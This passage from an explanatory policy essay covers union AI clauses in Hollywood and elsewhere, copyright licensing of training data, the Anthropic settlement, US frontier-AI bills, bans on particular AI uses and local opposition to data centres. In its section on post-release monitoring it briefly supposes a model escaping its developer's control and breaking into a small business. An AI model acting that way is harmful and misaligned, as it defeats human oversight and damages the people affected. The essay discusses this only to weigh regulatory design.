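The first question is whether the rules apply. The diner fits the definition of a synthetic because she gives the clear impression of being human, has no human voice and fills a role for which the studio has hired nobody. However, the union's terms cover only a limited number of extras, currently 26 in television. A twentieth diner would be covered, but if the restaurant already had 26 union extras, the studio could argue that she took no union job. It might also argue that "performers" do not include extras, whom the union's contracts often mention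 separately. The 2026 terms make this second argument harder because they refer to any human role that a human would otherwise perform.

The studio then has to notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule. It has to show that the diner brings "significant additional value" compared with both a live extra and a digital replica, which is a copy of a real performer's voice or likeness. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reported that the contract doesn't define the phrase. According to the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, producers usually justify synthetics by pointing to stunts that are too dangerous or physically impossible, or to characters who are themselves artificial. None of these reasons applies to a woman eating dinner. The studio could argue that the money it saved would improve the rest of the episode, and an arbitrator might have to decide whether that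 counts. Even adding a dangerous restaurant fire to the scene might not be enough, because the union would ask why the studio couldn't use a digital replica of a real extra.

If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages. The summary gives the union no explicit veto, so the studio could apparently film the scene and take the risk. But the damages can exceed what a human would have earned. If they were capped at that amount, $231, breaking the contract would cost the studio no more than hiring someone. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month, and a month's uncertainty over one diner would probably cost the studio far more than her wages. The deterrent may be weaker for a studio that wants synthetics throughout a series, since it could start early and spread the legal costs over hundreds of roles.

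Before the talks, people in the industry had expected the union to propose a simpler rule, under which studios would pay a human performer's wages into a fund whenever they used a synthetic performer. The idea was nicknamed the "Tilly Tax" after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Studio sources told TheWrap that they would not accept it because their use of synthetics was still hypothetical. The tax for the diner would have been $231, whereas studios cannot predict the cost of failing the 2026 test. Crabtree-Ireland regards that uncertainty as a deterrent in itself.

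A studio could have used the same diner much more easily under SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023). It had to notify the union and bargain in good faith over "appropriate consideration, if any", but it didn't need a reason for choosing a synthetic performer. The stricter terms applied to replicas, as the table shows.

| | Synthetic extra, 2023 | Synthetic extra, 2026 | Replica of a real extra, 2023 |
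|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | To the union | To the union, on a fixed schedule | To the extra, normally 48 hours before scanning |
| Condition for use | Good-faith bargaining | Bargaining and proof of "significant additional value" | The extra's consent, unless the scene stays substantially as recorded |
| Payment | Whatever the union negotiates, possibly nothing | Whatever the union negotiates | A day's pay for a separate scanning day; at least the daily minimum for use in another production |
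| Remedy | Money | Damages that may exceed a human's wages | Money |

The 2023 contract also barred studios from using replicas to avoid hiring the required number of extras. Before the agreement, the union had accused the studios of wanting to scan extras for half a day's pay and then use the copies for any purpose, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*. The AMPTP, which negotiates for the studios, called a similar accusation false in its *Statement from Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers* and said any use in another production would require consent and payment.

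The right to refuse a scan gives extras limited power. SAG-AFTRA's bulletin *A.I. Consent* (2024) acknowledged that a producer could refuse to hire someone who wouldn't be scanned. Since 2026 producers have needed a business reason for a scan, but they don't automatically have to disclose it. By protecting real people's likenesses, the 2023 terms also gave studios a reason to prefer synthetic performers, which can't refuse consent or ask for payment. The 2026 comparison with replicas removes some of that advantage.

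Members ratified the 2026 contract by 91.42 per cent to 8.58 per cent on a turnout of 19.25 per cent, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members 'Overwhelmingly Approve' 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Contract Agreement* (2026), so about 18 per cent of eligible members voted for it. The low turnout need not indicate discontent, since The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* noted that nobody had seriously expected a walkout. But the vote is poor evidence of what most actors think of the AI terms, because few members took part and the contract also covered pay and pensions.

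RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reported that critics within the union thought the test too vague and objected to giving up the right to strike over AI until 2030. The studios had proposed a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one. SAG-AFTRA replied in *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) that it accepted the extra year only after the employers had made it worthwhile. Four years is a long time in this field, since a four-year contract signed in July 2022 would have predated ChatGPT and expired only in mid-2026. The union did protect its future bargaining power, because studios may not use a performer's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the performer could refuse to work.

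The Writers Guild's 2026 deal has weaker AI terms than the actors' contract, and RedShark News suggested that writers accepted them in return for $321 million for their health plan. In October, SAG-AFTRA members also ratified four-year television animation contracts (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*). Lang (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections*, had described the deal's AI protections as expanded.

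### Whether the clauses hold

About 260 journalists at Politico and its sister publication E&E News have a union contract. In 2024 management published AI summaries of live political events and launched a tool that wrote reports for subscribers. The union filed grievances that August. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that the company had not given proper notice, bargained or provided human oversight, according to The NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The NewsGuild later announced that Politico had agreed in May 2026 to shut down both tools.

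This was a real victory, but it took 21 months, and by then the presidential election that the summaries had covered was long over. The company lost partly because it had ignored the procedure. An employer that gives 60 days' notice, bargains seriously and has an editor check the output might be able to introduce a similar tool, so the case doesn't establish that journalists can keep AI out of a newsroom.

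Unions can also fail to get a clause. In August 2026 an arbitration board in Ontario rejected a proposal that 57 hospitals notify the Ontario Public Service Employees Union whenever they anticipated using AI. The decision covered 14,000 employees. The board considered the contract's existing article on technological change broad enough to cover AI. If later arbitrators agree, these workers already have some protection, although they didn't get the early warning their union wanted.

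No comparable ruling has yet tested the promise at Eastern Illinois not to lay people off because of AI, but a dispute about moving work abroad gives some idea of how well a job-protection clause can work. In September 2026 an arbitrator ruled that Oxford University Press had broken its contract when it laid off 13 workers in 2024, according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Oxford University Press Workers Win Historic Offshoring Case*. The clause was enforceable, but the workers waited about two years for the decision.

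A more serious limitation is that most workers have no such contract. According to Axios, unions represented only 11.2 per cent of American workers in 2025, with 4.4 per cent in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance. Many of the office jobs that generative AI affects most therefore have no union protection. The unions answer that more people should join and that Congress should extend similar protections to everyone. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that rules negotiated by unions could easily become federal policy if Congress had the will. Congress has not adopted such a policy so far, and an employer without a union can meanwhile use AI to undercut a competitor that has one.

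Expiry is partly an advantage, because negotiators can update a clause when technology changes. CUPE tells its branches that no single AI clause can protect workers and that they should build up protection over several rounds of bargaining. SAG-AFTRA did this between 2023 and 2026. But each round depends on the union still having enough members whose work the employer needs, and successful automation reduces their number. Delaying job losses can still be valuable to someone who gets two more years of wages or time to retrain.

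Unions also have different stakes in the industry's growth. The president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers wrote in 2025 that AI, electrification and clean energy offered a "historic opportunity" for the union to grow. The American Federation of Teachers has accepted support from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are putting $23 million over five years into AI training for teachers. Its president, Randi Weingarten, nevertheless joined Bernie Sanders and other union leaders in April 2026 to demand that humans stay in charge.

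Some union members build data centres, which makes it harder for the labour movement to unite behind Sanders's proposed halt to data-centre construction. The halt would take work from these members immediately in the hope of protecting others later. The AFL-CIO's eight principles don't include such a halt. These members can still support contract clauses on AI, because an electrician who helps to build a data centre can also want a say over AI at work.

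## Licensing of training data and of developers

Most novelists, illustrators and composers are self-employed, so they have no employer to bargain with over AI and rely mainly on copyright. Many want AI companies to get a licence before training on their work. Safety campaigners who call for licensing usually mean government approval of powerful models. A company could pay for every book it trained on and still sell a model that helps people build weapons, or its model could pass every safety test despite being trained on pirated novels.

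### The creators' case

In July 2023 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, published a letter asking AI companies to obtain writers' consent, credit them and pay them fairly. More than 10,000 people signed it. Consent matters because copyright normally lets an author refuse a new use, such as a film adaptation, whatever the price. Credit is harder to give because a model learns from millions of works, and its developer usually can't tell which of them shaped a particular answer.

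A more practical form of credit is a public list of what a company trained on. In February 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and John Curtis (Republican) introduced the CLEAR Act, which would make companies disclose the copyrighted works they use to train generative AI (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators' Work*, 2026). Without disclosure, authors may never learn that a company used their work, so they wouldn't know to seek a license.

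Supporters of payment argue that AI companies already pay for engineers and computing power, and that training data is just as necessary. Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who resigned from the AI company Stability AI in 2023 over its use of copyrighted work, has often made this argument. Developers answer that a model learns from books much as a person does, and that nobody needs a licence to learn from a book. Creators reply that a human reader can't go on to produce thousands of competing books.

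### Who has to ask, and who negotiates

An opt-in system requires a company to get permission before it trains on a work, while an opt-out system lets it train unless the rights holder objects. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies mine text and data from works they can lawfully access unless the rights holder has reserved that right.

An opt-out leaves creators with most of the work. A photographer can put a notice on her own website but not on the copies other people posted elsewhere, and a developer can't easily remove a picture from a model it has already trained. Opt-in is difficult because somebody has to trace the owners of millions of works, including some who have died.

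Rights holders can negotiate individually or collectively. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some authors $2,500 a book to let an AI company train on their work for three years, and each author could refuse. Individual deals suit books better than poems or news photographs, which are seldom worth a separate negotiation. A collecting society can instead agree one price for many works and share out the money, as happens when radio stations play songs. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced in 2025 that it was developing a licence of this kind for AI training. Collective licensing pays members for works that no company would have sought to license separately, but it gives them less say over the price and the buyer. A collective licence can cover only those who join, or everyone who hasn't objected.

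### Campaigns in Britain and the United States

British campaigners mostly opposed a government proposal, made in December 2024, to let AI companies train on copyrighted work unless its owners opted out. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Annie Lennox, released an album of recordings of empty studios in protest, and newspapers ran a joint campaign called Make It Fair. In the House of Lords, the film director Beeban Kidron repeatedly won votes on amendments requiring AI companies to disclose the copyrighted work they had used, but the House of Commons rejected them each time.

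In March 2026 the government said it no longer favoured the opt-out. This success was defensive, because it kept the existing law in place without giving creators a new way to enforce it.

Americans have relied more on the courts. Visual artists sued Stability AI and other makers of image generators in January 2023, and the Authors Guild and a group of novelists sued OpenAI that September. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative-industry organisations, has lobbied and advertised for licensing. Hollywood's unions have raised AI training in contract talks, but a contract with a studio doesn't bind an AI company that copies films from the internet.

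### The law after the rulings of 2025 and 2026

In the United States, the main legal question is whether training counts as fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh several factors, including how much the copier transformed the work and whether the copying harms the market for it. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies within days of each other, but for very different reasons.

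Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books was fair use because it was highly transformative. He compared the plaintiffs' complaint about competing works to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Judge Vince Chhabria, ruling on a case against Meta, called this a poor comparison because a model, unlike a schoolchild, can produce an endless supply of competing books. He thought unlicensed training would often be illegal because the resulting models can flood the market with substitutes. Meta still won because the 13 authors who sued it had offered almost no evidence of this harm.

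ROSS Intelligence, an AI company, copied case summaries from the legal database Westlaw to train a rival search tool. In September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that this was not fair use. But the court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains open. The combined lawsuits of authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

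British law has no general fair-use defence, and its exception for computer analysis of texts covers only non-commercial research. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain without a licence therefore takes a serious legal risk, much of which it can avoid by training elsewhere. Getty Images, a photograph agency, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training for lack of evidence that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's argument that the finished model was an infringing copy, and Getty obtained permission to appeal.

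### What $1.5 billion bought

Anthropic's settlement with authors is the largest payment so far. It resolved claims over pirated books, though people often misread it as a fee for training. The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued the company in 2024. Alsup ruled against them on fair use but also found that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, which left the company facing a trial over the piracy alone. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026, as the news agency AP (2026) reported.

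The $1.5 billion settlement covers a little more than 482,000 books, which works out to about $3,112 a book before legal fees. Authors often have to share this with a publisher, and an equal split would leave the author about $1,556.

American law sets damages for copyright infringement at between $750 and $150,000 a work, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. If it had lost at trial, Anthropic would have owed between about $360 million and about $72 billion, which helps explain why it settled for $1.5 billion. Some class members objected that the payout was too small or that the lawyers were taking too much, but the judge overruled them, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

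The settlement resolved Anthropic's past liability for the listed books but gave the company no licence for future training. Alsup's view of training still stands as the opinion of one trial judge, and no appeal court will now review it in that case. Under that view, a company can buy a second-hand copy of a novel for a few dollars, scan it and train on it without paying the author. The $3,112 is therefore a price for piracy, and it gives authors some leverage over companies that used pirate sites but very little over one that buys its books.

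The claims process also provides some evidence about opt-in licensing. Authors or publishers claimed about 91 per cent of the books, so they can be found when there is enough money to collect. These were relatively easy cases, though, because the settlement covered only books with an American copyright registration, and roughly 43,000 still went unclaimed. If the owners of that many books missed an offer of $3,000, many more would presumably miss a notice telling them to opt out.

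### How a government would approve a model

Supporters of developer licensing compare advanced AI to medicines or aircraft, which companies can't sell until a regulator is satisfied that they are safe enough. This kind of licensing is separate from the question of who owns the training data. OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An approval system needs rules for which models it covers, what a developer submits, who tests the model, who decides on approval and what happens after release. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act is detailed enough to show the choices at each stage, though it is not a full licensing system.

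The threshold determines who has to take part. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets it at 10²⁶ computing operations for training a model, and larger developers have more duties. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and a "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Requiring both creates a loophole, because a laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing would never count as large. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the regulator raise these thresholds but not lower them as training becomes more efficient.

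In a full licensing system, the developer would then apply for a license, submitting evidence about what its model can do and how it plans to control the risks. FRONTIER requires similar documents but does not require developers to get permission. Large developers would have to register with the government and publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether to release a model or use it internally. Any developer above the computing threshold would also have to publish a report on each new model it deploys.

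Testing is currently the weakest stage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposals for federal rules depend on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. Private testers are also scarce. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the government should do the testing at first and hand it to approved private firms only if a healthy market develops. An earlier Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have assigned testing to the Department of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

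Whether a model can be released depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. Under a licence, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it. Under FRONTIER, the company can release it unless the government finds an imminent catastrophic risk, which roughly means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Commerce Secretary could then issue a provisional order of up to 45 days and a final order of up to 90, so the government would need a new finding after at most 135 days. The company could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

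The government already blocks some models without a formal licensing procedure. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* describes the Trump administration as regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. A formal licence could give developers more protection than they have now, because they could read the rules and appeal.

Monitoring continues after release because users find abilities that testers missed. FRONTIER would require annual audits and incident reports, and an outside verifier could inspect a very large developer's records at any time. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion would lose at most about 0.7 per cent of that revenue for a single violation lasting a whole year, so the emergency orders are probably the stronger deterrent. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, welcomes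 the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents but objects that the government would receive a lot of information and could act only on large events. If a model escaped its developer's control and broke into one small business, the developer would have to report it, but the government might have no grounds to stop the model.

### The three bills of December 2026

Congress had three serious proposals for advanced AI by early December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ greatly from a June draft, which would have overridden state AI laws for three years, including a Californian law on disclosing training data (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*,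 2026). That draft, though a safety bill, would also have set back copyright campaigners.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
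| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards and power to block release |
| Limits on the pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | Regulator may limit growth in capabilities |

Only the MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, clearly fits the definition of developer licensing. Schiff had argued in September for independent monitors inside AI companies. The FRONTIER Act licenses the organisations that check developers, rather than the developers themselves. *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, by King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends this design, arguing that detailed technical standards written into law would soon be out of date.

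Many campaign groups want the government to set the standards itself. In September 2026, ARI and organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding standards and mandatory independent testing (ARI, 2026). FRONTIER doesn't meet their demand for binding standards, but the SAFE draft does. Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, said companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

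The SAFE draft could also regulate models before their release. It would let the regulator limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but the draft's weakness is that most of the other measures would start 18 months later, when developers might have released several more generations of models.

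### Whether licensing protects the largest companies

Critics of both kinds of licensing argue that large companies can afford it and their smaller rivals can't. The Anthropic settlement gives a rough idea of the cost of licensing training data. If licences for a similar library cost about as much per book, a start-up that had spent $1 billion on AI would have to more than double its budget, while the expense would be small for the richest developers. Exclusive deals could make this worse by keeping a publisher's whole catalogue from everyone else. Developer licensing requires lawyers and auditors and causes delays, and officials may come to depend on the few companies that understand the technology.

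Supporters of developer licensing usually answer the objection that it would shut out newcomers by proposing thresholds. Representative Scott Franklin, who co-sponsored the July version of FRONTIER, said it focused only on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The heaviest duties would apply only after a company had spent $10 billion, so they would not fall on struggling newcomers. The cost of chips already keeps most people out of this market, and an audit adds comparatively little. The objection is more convincing for developers just below a threshold, who would have a reason to stay there, and for those who publish their models for anyone to download, since they can't easily monitor or withdraw a model afterwards.

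The behaviour of the large companies offers mixed evidence on whether they want licensing as protection from competitors. OpenAI's early support for it led many people to suspect this motive, and OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* shows that the company still wants a say in the rules. But if strict rules mainly helped the leaders, one would expect them to lobby for the strictest ones. Anthropic instead circulated a draft that, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, was much weaker than FRONTIER and arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous release. Transformer, which published this criticism, favours strong regulation, but the episode still suggests that large companies are more likely to weaken a licensing law than to use a strict one against their rivals.

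Thresholds are less useful for copyright, because an illustrator loses as much when a small company copies her work as when a large one does. Fees for a collective licence could depend on a developer's revenue, so start-ups and universities would pay much less. Free data doesn't necessarily help small developers catch up, since the companies with the most computing power can benefit most from it.

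### Jobs and legitimacy

Paying for data doesn't stop AI from replacing the people who produced it. An illustrator might receive a one-time fee and then lose commissions every year. Refusing a licence may not help her much, because copyright protects particular pictures, not a style, and a model can learn to illustrate children's books from the work of artists who accepted. Workers such as call-centre staff usually own no copyright in the conversations used to train their replacements, so they would get nothing.

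Supporters of copyright licensing can reply that it was never meant to serve as employment law, and that an artist who is going to lose income is better off with a fee. Licences can also forbid particular uses, such as imitating a named author. If other courts accept Chhabria's reasoning about flooded markets, copyright law would take some account of replacement, because harm to creators' sales would count against the developer. Developer licensing offers even less protection for jobs. FRONTIER's definition of catastrophic harm covers deaths, serious injuries and property damage, so a model could put a million people out of work without meeting it.

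Some critics on the left object to licensing because it makes AI look legitimate. In their view, paying for training data lets companies treat a wrong as a business expense, and government approval of developers reassures the public about a technology that should not exist. Reformers answer that companies are already selling these models without paying for the data or getting approval. A right to consent includes the right to refuse every offer, so an artist who would never sell her work to AI companies can still demand that right.

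## Bans on particular uses and on new data centres

Supporters of bans on particular uses of AI think no licence conditions could make those uses acceptable, but they would allow other uses. Residents who want to keep data centres out of their town also want a limited ban, though usually because they object to the building rather than the AI it runs.

### Why ban a use outright

One argument for a ban is that some acts are wrong however well a machine performs them. On this view, a decision to kill must be made by someone who understands what killing means and can answer for it, so better sensors would not make an autonomous weapon acceptable. A similar objection applies to surveillance, which becomes more intrusive as it becomes more accurate. Critics reply that results matter more, and that if a machine could tell civilians from soldiers more reliably than a frightened recruit, a ban would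 lead to more civilian deaths. Some supporters of a ban accept this, much as many people oppose torture even where it might work.

The other argument for a ban is that some harm cannot be repaired afterwards. The law deals with most faulty products through recalls and compensation, which are no use to someone a weapon has killed by mistake. Someone whose face a company has copied into a database cannot change it as they would a stolen password. By itself, this argument would also justify banning cars and surgery, which kill people too. It is more convincing where the harm is common, or where a safer method brings most of the same benefit. Anyone who relies on it should be willing to lift the ban if good evidence shows that the harm is rare, whereas someone who thinks the act itself is wrong has no reason to.

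### Autonomous weapons

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has sought a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2013, but no treaty specifically bans them. Governments have mostly discussed them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN agreement whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a ban. No country has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where 166 states voted for a non-binding resolution on these weapons in December 2024 and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The general laws of war still require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, whatever weapon they use. Willing states could negotiate a treaty among themselves, as they did on landmines in 1997, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons would probably stay out.

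AI companies can also try to forbid a use by contract. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one in September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). One company's refusal is a weak substitute for a treaty because a government can often buy another company's model.

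People who reject killer robots do not necessarily reject other military AI. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, studied this with a survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland). They measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy by asking how far people agreed with three statements:

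- Machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.
- Autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms.
- It is morally unacceptable to use lethal autonomous weapons.

The researchers left accuracy, civilian deaths and escalation out of all three statements to isolate the objection to the act itself. Someone who mainly fears malfunctions might still agree with all three.

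The respondents also rated the appropriateness of six military uses on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from finding supply routes in satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Principled opposition had almost no association with support for the six uses taken together (a standardised coefficient of −0.02, where zero means no association), but it was clearly associated with lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system (−0.17). Even for that system, the belief that AI benefits society was a much stronger predictor of support (0.74). The researchers' registered plan did not include the analysis of that single system, so it deserves a little less confidence than the main result.

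The fully autonomous system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. People were therefore reluctant about it but not firmly against it. The survey described a defensive weapon, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive one would be more strongly linked to principled opposition. These results suggest that a campaign with a narrow demand would find more support than one against military AI in general. Warnings about AI might not help the general campaign, because people who saw more risks in AI were slightly more favourable to military uses. They may think their own army can't do without a dangerous technology, though the survey could not test this.

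A ban on full autonomy would also leave a large gap, because software could still propose targets as long as an officer approved each one. American air strikes on Iran in 2026 reportedly relied on AI to select targets. If the officer has only seconds to decide, human control is little more than a formality. Campaigners therefore ask for "meaningful" human control, which would require the officer to understand what the system is doing and be able to stop it. This is much harder to verify than whether an officer approved the target.

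### Surveillance and policing

The European Union has the broadest set of bans on civilian uses. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, listed eight prohibited practices, and the prohibitions took effect in February 2025:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm
- scoring people's social behaviour so that they suffer unjustified treatment
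- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people live in public places for law enforcement, with exceptions

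Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the rules have large exceptions. Police may still use live facial recognition to look for missing people, prevent an imminent attack or find suspects in serious crimes, if national law allows it. They may also search recorded footage under looser rules. The Act does not cover military or national-security uses. Opponents of facial recognition worry that once a city has installed the cameras for an exceptional case, only the law prevents routine use, and a later government can relax it.

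The ban on predicting crime is narrow as well. Critics of predictive policing mainly object that officers record more crime where they patrol more, and the software then sends them back to the same streets. The Act bans some predictions about individuals but not predictions about places, so this problem can continue. Santa Cruz, California, went further in 2020 and banned its police from using predictive policing.

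Congress has passed no general ban on facial recognition, but cities have passed their own. San Francisco's covers only city departments, while Portland, Oregon, in 2020 also banned private businesses from using the technology in places open to the public. City bans can be easy to get around. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked forces elsewhere to run searches for them. European regulators have also had trouble enforcing rules against companies abroad. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 cases of people challenging AI systems. In one, Clearview AI, an American company that built a face database from pictures on the internet, did not comply with European privacy fines. Regulators had little power over it because it had no offices or assets in the EU.

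### Chatbots for therapy and for children

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but nobody may offer therapy conducted by a chatbot, and each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Supporters of the law mostly argue that the harm can be irreparable, since bad advice to a suicidal person can be fatal. The ban is easiest to enforce against products sold as therapy. It probably does little to stop people from confiding in general-purpose chatbots, which some do because they can't afford a therapist or face a long wait.

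California regulates children's use of companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, but does not ban it. Since January 2026, operators have had to maintain a procedure for responding to talk of suicide and regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have banned companion chatbots for children unless the operator could show that the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. In Congress, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. Any such ban requires companies to check users' ages, so adults would also have to give up some privacy.

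### Why residents oppose data centres

Opponents of a data centre can sometimes win at a single meeting, while opponents of particular uses of AI often wait years for a legislature to act. On 23 September 2025 hundreds of people came to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, a community of about 8,000 where the usual audience is about three. More than 100 spoke against a billion-dollar project, and the meeting lasted until after 2 a.m., according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. An organiser said the crowd ranged from goths to grandmothers with walkers.

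One of the better-founded complaints about data centres is that they raise electricity bills. A large data centre may need new power lines and substations, and utilities sometimes spread the cost over all their customers. One resident told local media that the cost "goes to the people" (Fortune, 2026). Companies including Microsoft have promised not to pass on these costs, but many voters don't believe them.

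Water comes up even more often, and almost two-thirds of the Howell speakers mentioned it. Understanding AI considers this worry greatly exaggerated, because data centres use little water compared with farms or factories. That is fair for national totals, but a big site can still strain a small town's supply. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), developers promote closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, while critics answer that even efficient systems can be too much at the largest sites.

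Nearby residents also dislike the constant noise of cooling fans and the loss of farmland. Others object to tax breaks for very rich companies, particularly since a finished data centre employs few people. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 66 to 34 per cent to require voter approval for tax incremental districts above $10 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). In such a district, the extra property tax from new development pays for the project's own roads and pipes before it helps fund other services.

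### Peculiar, Missouri, and the tools of local opposition

The developer Diode Ventures proposed a $1.5 billion data centre in Peculiar, a small town south of Kansas City. Residents organised against it under the name "Don't Dump Data on Peculiar". In October 2024 the town's elected board removed data centres from the uses its zoning code permitted, which ended the project.

A zoning code divides a town into areas and lists what people may build in each. If a use is listed, a developer who meets the standards can usually expect a permit, and opponents have to argue about details such as the height of a wall. If the use isn't listed, the developer has to persuade the town to change its law. Peculiar's board took data centres off the list, so it didn't have to prove that this one would be noisy or use too much water. The change also blocked any similar proposal, though a later board could reverse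 it.

Local power to block data centres is weaker in some states. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). The developer had sued the township for unlawfully excluding a legitimate land use, and the township settled. Small governments may settle because they can't afford a long lawsuit against a company with billions to spend.

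A moratorium is easier to defend because it is temporary. Howell Township adopted a six-month moratorium in November 2025, and the developer later withdrew. More than 100 communities had moratoria by March 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban early that year, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026). New York State adopted a one-year halt in July.

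Residents can also vote directly on limits to data centres. Bonatesta (2026) reported in *Voters favored limiting data center development* that voters favoured limits in 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November 2026. Huq counted 46 out of 47 for the same month, perhaps using a broader definition. Five of the measures were full bans and twelve were partial bans, so most of these voters were not deciding whether to exclude data centres entirely.

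### Counting the blocked projects

Three organisations publish the main counts, but they measure different things.

| Source of count | Period | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2025 | Cancelled | At least 25 | More than $50 billion |
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or stalled | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| Heatmap | January–March 2026 | Cancelled | At least 20 | More than $41.7 billion |
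| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

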